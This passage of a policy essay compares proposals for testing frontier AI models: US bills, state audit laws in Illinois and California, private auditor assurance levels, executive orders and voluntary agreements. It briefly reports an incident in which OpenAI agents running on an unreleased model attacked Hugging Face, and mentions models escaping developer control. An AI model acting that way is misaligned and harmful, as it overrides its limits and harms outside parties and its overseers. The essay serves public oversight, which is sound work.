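An earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give the work to the Department of Energy. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would cover AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass it into law.

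Developers of these systems would have to take part in a testing programme and hand over what the department requested, including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and publishing a model openly would count as deployment. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests, with attackers as skilled as a sophisticated criminal or state. Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties, which suggests that the sponsors do not see secrecy as a complete barrier to outside testers.

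The bill bans deployment only by developers that fail to cooperate, and it sets no standard that a model must meet. A developer could hand over everything, receive a report that its model was dangerous, and release the model anyway. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests. On a natural reading, a cooperating developer could release its model before the tests ended. If the department decided instead that taking part meant completing the tests, the developer might have to wait indefinitely.

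The bill covers models that stay inside the company, because anyone who takes steps to start a large enough training run must take part, whether or not they plan to release the result. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill instead ties the NSA's review to deployment. In an incident like OpenAI's, the older bill would probably give officials a better chance of seeing the model in time.

*Review* (2025), a commentary on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the bill gives the department no regulatory authority over developers and no new money. But it calls the combination of compulsory information and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that this would grow into active regulation. The bill's text gives some support to this prediction, because it would require the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements,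 within 360 days. The testing programme itself would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking entry, *S. 2938*, listed no later action as of June 2026. The House sent the Gottheimer and Lawler bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but it is unclear what they will do about AI. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked that the government have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

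### The comparison with medicines

People who favour licensing often compare frontier models with medicines. Before a company can sell a new medicine, it normally has to pay for trials in people and persuade a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that the medicine is effective for a stated use and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Anderljung and colleagues cite an American poll from January 2022 in which 52% supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does for drugs.

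A medicine stays the same after a regulator approves it, but a developer may change a hosted AI model every week. Customers can also connect the model to new tools, which can increase its abilities without any change to its weights. And regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, while people use a general-purpose model for tasks that its developer never considered.

The lack of a pass mark is a bigger problem. A drug trial compares patients who took the medicine with those who didn't, using a measure chosen in advance. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 comment on proposals for a federal AI law, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that the necessary evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors did not yet exist, and it expected them to take years to build. Without a standard, a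 licensing agency would have to decide case by case what was safe enough, and developers could not know in advance what would satisfy it.

The case for reviewing AI models before release is stronger in two respects than the case for reviewing medicines. A dangerous model can hurt people who have never used it, while most of a bad medicine's harm falls on the people who take it. Doctors can also stop prescribing a medicine, but a model's weights stay in circulation once they are published.

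The American AI Security Act resembles the review before human drug trials more than it does final drug approval. In the United States, a company that wants to begin testing a new drug in people must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days, after which it can start unless the FDA objects. This kind of review doesn't need a fixed pass mark, since the regulator only has to identify problems serious enough to justify stopping. That makes it a more realistic model than final approval for frontier AI in the next few years.

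### What a 30- or 60-day wait would cost

The most common objection to review is that it delays releases. How much it delays a developer depends on how often the developer releases new models. Suppose a company finishes a major model every two months, starting on 1 January 2027, and submits each one to the NSA the day it is ready.

| Model | Finished | Released after 30 days | Released after 60 days |
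|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 31 January | 2 March |
| B | 1 March | 31 March | 30 April |
| C | 1 May | 31 May | 30 June |

The company still releases a model about every two months, because its engineers can work on the next one while the NSA examines the last. A 30-day review puts customers half a cycle behind the company's engineers, and a 60-day review puts them a full generation behind, since model B is finished by the time model A goes on sale. The company loses a month or two of revenue from model A, but each later model is still its newest product for about two months.

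Changes the NSA requested would add to the delay. If the agency asked on day 30 for a safeguard that took three weeks to build, the company would release the model on day 51. If the safeguard counted as a substantial modification and needed its own review, the release would slip to day 81, after the next model was ready.

Extensions could also affect competition. If two companies finished similar models on the same day and the NSA extended only one review, the other company would have the market to itself for 30 days, half the time until both had their next models ready. The NSA would need to be able to justify each extension to a company that was losing customers because of it.

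Weekly updates could not each go through a 30-day review, because at least four updates to the same model would be waiting at any time. A fix for a newly discovered safety flaw would also have to wait, while people kept using the flawed version. The bill avoids this by covering only substantial modifications, but a developer could split a large change into several small ones. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers instead repeat a short risk assessment about every three months and before any large update.

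New Jersey 101.5 reports that Gottheimer answers the complaint about delay by saying his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" but about deploying it safely. A month is a modest wait if the danger is a biological weapon, but it may be too short for a good test. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* recommended six months for GPT-4's generation, which on the schedule above would leave customers three models behind. The NSA would also have to keep up with submissions. Three developers releasing models at this rate would submit 18 a year, and if every review took 60 days, the agency would always have three under way.

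### Caution, incumbents and political control

A reviewing agency may also be biased towards refusal. The public will blame officials if they clear a model that later helps someone attack a power grid, but hardly anyone will notice if they hold back a model that would have helped scientists find a treatment. This gives officials a career incentive to ask for one more safeguard.

Supporters can reply that the deadline in the American AI Security Act limits this bias, and that the right to go to court in the Senate draft would too. The deadline penalises an agency that fails to decide, but the NSA could still meet it by issuing excessively cautious recommendations on the last day. A lawsuit could easily take longer than the two months before a model's successor was ready. Requiring the agency to give written reasons for each recommendation, and to publish as many as security allows, would at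 least let outsiders see whether it was asking for too much.

Review could also strengthen the companies that already lead the industry. A large developer can more easily afford staff with security clearances and a month without sales than a new one can. Anderljung and colleagues accept that licensing could concentrate power in licensed companies, and propose public support for smaller developers' compliance costs. A compute threshold also helps, because a company that can pay for a very large training run can probably pay for a review. But developers are learning to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models, and lowering it would subject smaller companies to review.

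Foreign developers may gain more from government review than American incumbents do. If American companies have to wait and Chinese developers of open-weight models do not, some customers will switch to Chinese models. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese-developed models from federal agencies, but American businesses and the rest of the world could still use them. A longer wait would make switching more attractive, which is another reason to keep reviews short and limit them to the few models that could do irreversible damage.

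The power to delay a release is also valuable to politicians. Anderljung and colleagues worry that "narrow political interests" could abuse it. The choice of the NSA adds a conflict of interest, because the agency spies on foreign computer networks and could itself use a model that is good at breaking into them. Rejecting the legislation would not remove political influence, however. Even without a licensing law, the White House reportedly asked for new models to be kept from British testers. A statute would make such interventions easier to enforce, but it could also subject them to deadlines and let companies challenge them in court.

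## The case for private auditors under public supervision

A government can require AI companies to submit to inspection but leave most of the inspecting to private firms and non-profits, as it does with company accounts. It can then concentrate on setting standards, accrediting auditors and penalising those who do the job badly. An administration that wanted to favour one developer or punish another would have to influence several auditors instead of one agency.

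### Why supporters prefer private auditors

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest argument against relying mainly on government auditors. Frontier models change quickly, and most governments struggle to hire and keep the specialists who understand them. A private auditor can recruit faster, and can bring in a subcontractor for a few weeks when an audit requires expertise in pathogens or computer security. It can also keep the same people assigned to a company for years.

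AISI's record shows that a determined government can attract good testers. But following several companies all year takes more people than testing a few models before release, so the staffing argument for private auditors is strongest for continuous monitoring.

Brundage and colleagues also want to spread power over AI. Governments will already regulate the companies and make decisions about national security, and putting them in charge of audits as well would concentrate oversight. But a private market can also become concentrated. Four firms audit most of the world's largest companies, and far fewer people can audit a frontier developer than can audit a company's accounts. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, which would take years to build.

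They want public supervision of private auditors because they expect audits to turn into "compliance theater" without it. They propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke auditors' accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

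Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They know the work well, but they also stand to benefit if there is more of it.

### What an audit can establish

An audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, requires confidential material, so even a very thorough test of a public chatbot would not count. An audit should also cover the whole company, because a sound finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. A developer's best-known product may be well controlled while the company runs a riskier model internally. Or a company may protect its public service carefully but store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could use the model without the safeguards.

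An audit proves less the more the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Undisclosed systems; differences between documents and practice |
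| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internal workings, incident records, governance records and staff | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
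| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and sites inspected at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain.

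The incident at OpenAI shows how much the audit level matters. An AAL-1 audit of one of the company's public products would almost certainly have missed agents running on an unreleased research model. AAL-2 auditors would have interviewed staff and read about earlier incidents, but they would have learned of the warnings in May only if they had spoken to the right team. AAL-3 auditors, with continuous access to internal messages about safety, would have had a much better chance of finding them.

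In January 2026, however, only AAL-1 was ready for use. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon, and AAL-4 late that year. The best argument for private auditors, that they can work continuously inside companies, therefore depends on a kind of audit that was not yet available. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues expect governments would probably have to take part, because auditors would need to be backed by enforcement powers and have access to national security information.

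### Illinois and California

Illinois became the first US state to require audits when its governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had wide support, with votes of 110 to 0 in the state's House and 52 to 5 in its Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Annual audits, starting in 2028, check whether they have complied with this requirement. The framework must cover the use of models inside the company, so auditors would have a reason to ask about unreleased ones.

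The law lists the subjects that a framework must address but leaves the developer to decide what level of risk is too high. A developer with lax limits could pass its audit by following them. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues say that audits need meaningful standards.

California has focused on the auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that supporters such as the Omidyar Network (2026) regard as companions. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing these organizations on grounds that include misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity, according to the bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state register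 of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

But SB 813 does not oblige any developer to hire one of these organisations. The main legal incentive is that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may take into account that the system was audited to a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case. That may persuade careful companies to pay for an audit, but a company with something to hide can decline one.

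| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor |
| Who pays | The developer, but the fee cannot depend on the result | The developer, at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result | Ideally somebody else, and always somebody else at AAL-3 |
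| What the auditor sees | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Whatever the developer agrees to show | More at each assurance level |
| Who reads the report | The developer gets the full report; the state and the public get a redacted one | No duty to publish individual audits; each organisation reports yearly on its methods | The company's board gets the full report, as do regulators in some cases; outsiders get a summary |
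| What follows from a bad one | No automatic penalty, but the state can sue over breaches of the law | No automatic penalty | Customers, insurers and regulators can act on it |

Illinois will require audits but have no public body to accredit or discipline the auditors, while California will have such a body but let developers avoid its auditors. An Illinois developer could combine compulsory audits with public supervision by choosing an auditor that California had designated, but neither law requires this.

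The Illinois law gives auditors a broad right to "materials" but does not expressly entitle them to test a model or question staff. An auditor could argue that it must test safeguards to judge whether they work. The developer might reply that the law requires an audit of compliance, for which documents are enough. The developer can also make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking, which protects trade secrets but makes the auditors' reasoning harder to check later.

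Even a damning report may have modest consequences. If it shows a developer broke its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, about the smallest the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The report might matter more to insurers and customers, if the developer leaves enough of it unredacted.

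The Act does not penalize auditors for careless work. However, the lead auditor must sign the report, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures have improved financial audits.

Opponents argue that the states are moving too early. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a register of auditors without clear standards would create distrust. The Chamber is right that standards are lacking. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. A first set of standards for evaluators, AEF-1, covers matters such as access and conflicts of interest but does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

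Waiting for a finished profession also has a problem, because few people will train as auditors until companies have to hire them. Illinois has tried to deal with this by delaying its audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated in spring 2026 that the delay left about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. That may be enough for AAL-1 audits, which evaluators have already tried, but it is a short time to train people for anything more ambitious.

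Public supervision would also add considerably to the cost of a system with only a few companies to audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the Government Operations Agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. That is small compared with a frontier developer's revenue, but many times the price of a single audit.

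### Federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would each extend outside evaluation nationwide.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours. In Illinois, the auditor gives its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to send the state a redacted copy, so the state might not learn for a month that an auditor has found a model can break into hospital networks.

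The government's power to act on the warning would be more limited. It could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

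Anthropic's draft would let a developer proceed unless the government could prove its case, almost the reverse of the American AI Security Act, under which the developer would have to wait for the NSA. Requiring a court order protects companies from political interference, a serious concern when officials can stop a product. But proving a near-term risk of that size would be difficult, especially for a new kind of model. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed caused damage on this scale. The department would not have to wait for a disaster, because the test concerns future risk, but a judge might still want to know why the model was more dangerous than its predecessors.

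The law would cover Anthropic, among other companies, and the narrow conditions for a halt suit developers. The duty to report within 72 hours is less convenient for them, because they would have to give the government bad news before they had time to edit it.

Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including rules on outside evaluation, and could therefore displace the Illinois audits. A developer can comply with the Illinois Act by following federal rules that the state has designated, but those rules must require audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. The draft might not meet this condition, and the condition would no longer matter if Congress overrode the Illinois Act.

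### Evaluators who work inside the company

An annual audit can miss whatever happens between visits. Embedded evaluators of the kind Australia's parliamentary committee envisages are meant to catch such events. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to having them, without waiting for a law.

The arrangement comes close to AAL-3, but an "embedded" evaluator with a desk and a staff badge may still lack access to the models that matter. Brundage and colleagues would give AAL-3 auditors the authority to examine any system or decision, interview all relevant staff, and observe major decisions as the company makes them. They would also require somebody other than the company to pay, and an oversight body to receive the unredacted reports. A voluntary commitment could include all of this, but it could also leave the company free to choose the evaluator, limit the work and end the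 arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

Evaluators may depend on a developer even when it pays them no fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI. That is about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. METR also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack, and that model could share their blind spots. None of this shows that METR softened its findings, but an organisation that could not have afforded the investigation without the company's help may find it harder to do the next one if their relationship worsens.

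Working inside a company also makes auditors more likely to see things as its staff do. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, had auditors permanently based in Enron's Houston headquarters, but this access did not make them independent.

### What Enron's auditors got wrong

Enron hid debts and inflated its profits, partly by trading with companies that its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Refusing to sign the accounts would have put both payments at risk. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from work on the company.

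Brundage and colleagues blame failures such as Enron's on auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. This doesn't quite fit Enron's auditor, Andersen, as a whole, because Enron supplied less than 1% of its worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But Enron was vital to Andersen's Houston office and to the careers of the partners who ran the account. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but such a limit would not have caught the problem at Andersen. An AI auditor would also need rules about how it pays and promotes individuals.

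Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The new AI laws copy it only in part.

- Independent members of a listed company's board, instead of its managers, now hire the auditor and set its fee. Neither Illinois nor SB 813 requires this, so the executives whose decisions are under examination can choose the examiner.
- Auditors can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Illinois forbids an auditor and a developer to have a financial interest in each other, which might not cover a consulting contract. SB 813 asks the state to consider whether financial relationships affect an organisation's judgement.
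- The partner leading an audit must hand it over after five years, and a firm has to wait a year before auditing a company whose top executives recently worked on its audit. Illinois and SB 813 have no such rules. An earlier version of AB 1405 did restrict audits for companies that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months, according to LegiList.
- The PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. California comes closest to copying it, because the state will be able to withdraw a designation, but SB 813 does not provide for routine inspection of audits. Illinois has no equivalent.

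AB 1405 also relies on the accounting profession's own rules. According to CalMatters' digest, the bill would exempt licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence requirements, and the state would notify the California Board of Accountancy of violations. This would make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market. They have long experience handling confidential records and managing conflicts of interest, but would probably have to hire or subcontract most of the people they need to test models.

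Under Sarbanes–Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that conflicts of interest have persisted since the reform. They also cite Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after its auditor had approved its accounts for years. Wirecard was subject to European rules rather than Sarbanes–Oxley, but it also paid its own auditor.

Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on an audit's result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a good report, but not from replacing the auditor after a bad one. Losing a client would hurt an auditor more in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An auditor with five equally large clients would earn 20% of its revenue from each, and would need more than ten to bring every client's share below 10%. Auditors could find other work, but consulting for AI companies would bring back the conflict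 of interest that Andersen had.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies they audit. Illinois's law already charges large developers for the cost of administering it, and the state could extend that charge to pay for audits and choose the auditors itself. A $1 million audit would take about 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developers the law covers. Choosing auditors would give state officials some of the influence that private auditing was supposed to spread more widely, but they could limit it by assigning auditors at random from an accredited list.

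## The case for voluntary testing and against compulsory powers

Defenders of voluntary testing expect a government to learn more from a company that is cooperating than from one that is defending itself, so they want developers to keep the right to refuse outside testing. A regulator, a review before release or a compulsory audit would each take away that right. Some defenders see voluntary testing as a foundation for later rules. Others want the state only to make developers disclose what they are doing, and would leave the courts to deal with any harm.

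### Why a developer might show more to a partner

Suppose a developer's engineers suspect that their new model could help someone attack a power grid. A government institute that cannot punish anyone is a good place to take that suspicion. Its testers may know more than the engineers about how such attacks work, and their findings will help the engineers fix the model. If the testers worked for a body that could fine the company or delay the launch, the engineers would probably have to talk to a lawyer first.

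American practice gives this argument some support. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, developers give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and CAISI can run tests in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI has therefore tested the kind of model that evaluators most want to see, even though it has no legal powers. The European Commission has extensive powers, but it is known only to have asked for documents and explanations, and it may not have tested any models.

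The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, whose powers date only from August 2026. The count of 40 evaluations also leaves out whatever developers kept from CAISI, including any models they never submitted, a number outsiders can't know.

Agreements are also quicker to change than statutes. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, the month the EU's AI Act entered into force. The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until two years later, and by then CAISI had renegotiated both agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But a company or a government can loosen an agreement just as quickly, without a parliamentary vote and perhaps without telling anybody.

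Compulsory testing has drawbacks even when it produces good information. It delays releases, burdens small companies more than large ones, and stops developers from choosing whom to trust with their secrets. A developer that doubts an agency's ability to prevent leaks can currently decline the tests or negotiate stricter precautions.

The last objection is that politicians could abuse a power to delay products. The American government's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 showed that voluntary arrangements may not avoid this danger.

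### What AISI and CAISI agree with developers

The American agreements are memorandums of understanding (MOUs), which record what each side intends to do and which courts usually won't enforce. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reported that the first two let the institute, since renamed CAISI, test new models before and after release. It would assess the models' capabilities and risks, and in return advise the companies on making them safer. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs".

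AISI also gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements with the major developers. According to Kelly, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart, so Anthropic had to provide access only once to inform both governments.

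The developer gets expert testing and an early warning of flaws, and can tell customers that a government institute examined its model. The public may get much less. AISI publishes some of its findings, although no British law requires it to. Gizmodo reports doubts about whether CAISI can still share its findings.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

A month before the United States chose a voluntary system, its government was considering a compulsory one. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the White House was weighing a formal government review of all new models. Some officials wanted a weaker system that would give the government first access but no power to stop a release. According to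 the Miami Herald, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, confirmed that officials were studying an order that would let the administration block models it judged unsafe.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He had reportedly taken calls from several technology leaders, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, cites reports by Politico and others that Sacks warned him the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. White House staff had believed that Sacks supported the order.

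The Washington Times (2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. The industry reportedly feared that the 90-day window would delay products or prevent companies from sharing models with allied countries' testers.

Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cut the window to 30 days and set out a procedure that developers may choose to follow.

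1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
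4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although Mitchell describes it as 30 days before release. If a developer planned to give the partners a covered model on 1 May, the government could have it from 1 April, but the public might not get it until June, if at all.

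The timing makes sense because the order is mainly about cyber defence. A hospital or water company that can use the model before criminals do has a chance to find and repair its own weaknesses. British experience suggests this head start is valuable. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots using frontier AI helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. But the order's definition depends entirely on cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreement with the developer.

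The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) justifies this by saying that the government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

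The clause denying any licensing power stops officials from reading one into the order, but it does not stop Congress from creating one. Another clause preserves the authority that agencies already have under other laws, and one agency used that authority within weeks.

### How voluntary the American reviews are

In June the Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government restored access only after weeks of negotiation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI complied, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" (quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

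A White House official said that companies took part voluntarily and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases". But The Next Web reported that developers would now need the government's explicit approval for their lists of trusted partners, which they had previously drawn up themselves. Semafor called the reviews "nominally voluntary", which seems about right, because a company that has just watched the government force a rival's product off the market has a strong reason to agree when asked.

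If American developers cooperate with CAISI partly because the Commerce Department can hurt them, their cooperation is poor evidence that testing works best without compulsion. It might even suggest that developers can share a good deal of information with a technical agency while another part of the same government holds power over them. The British committee proposes something close to this arrangement.

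It also weakens the argument about political power. The June directive and the request to OpenAI lacked most of the protections that a licensing statute could give developers, and a company that agrees to a request has no decision to challenge in court.

The government has made the system harder to judge by keeping its details private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the framework that officials had written under the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. There is good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold. There seems to be less reason to withhold what happens when officials and a developer disagree, or how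 long a partner can expect to wait. Much of what outsiders know comes from leaks. For example, GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that officials plan to leave out open-weight models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, but according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, its chief executive attended and did not sign.

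The Accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they break into computer systems unintentionally. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. Finally, a committee of independent board members should receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

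None of this gives the government access to a model. The outside auditor reports to the company's board, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The Accord therefore resembles the private auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose, but it lacks the public body that would supervise the auditors under their proposal.

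The Accord's wording is also weak. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official at CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for national security risks. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Accord, the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards.

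The Accord could still matter in a lawsuit. A judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care might ask why it lacked controls that its own leaders had publicly said every company should have. The signatories also left open the possibility that their measures would later become law.

### Disclosure and liability without testing

Some supporters of voluntary testing value it partly as preparation for possible legislation. An institute that has tested dozens of models can tell legislators which tests work and which rules would be pointless. The British government takes roughly this view. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain's approach as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the American one. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government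 said it would consider how companies should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Britain could end up with compulsory reporting and voluntary testing. In the spring, OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI, which suggests that it also wants testing to grow.

People who want only disclosure and liability see less need for an institute. They think officials are unlikely to understand a model better than its developer does, so the state should make the developer publish its safety practices and pay for any damage. Customers, researchers and journalists can read what the developer publishes, and the risk of a lawsuit gives it a reason to look for flaws even if no inspector does.

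Two American states have adopted the disclosure half of this idea, California with SB 53 and New York with the RAISE Act. Both laws require developers to publish information but do not give officials access to the models. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, both place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, a notable gap in a law that depends on companies being honest about themselves.

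The Hugging Face attack suggests how much such a law might add. If the RAISE Act had been in force and its 72-hour reporting period had started when OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company told the public. A report in late May would have been more useful, but the law would have required one only if the early warnings one of OpenAI's teams saw then had counted as a reportable incident.

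Liability has a different weakness, which is that a company can lose only what it has. If a company worth $10 billion releases a model that causes $100 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of the harm, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. The victims would also have to prove what went wrong when the company holds most of the evidence. Liability works better for ordinary, repeated harms than for the catastrophes that led governments to seek access.

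The Trump administration fits neither group neatly. It tests models by agreement, but its fact sheet on the June order also lists a December 2025 order against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that it believes state laws create. Sacks also counts state legislatures among the sources of "bureaucratic hurdles". On this view, voluntary testing is a substitute for regulation, and a successful testing programme would be a reason never to legislate.

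### Delayed and withheld releases in Europe

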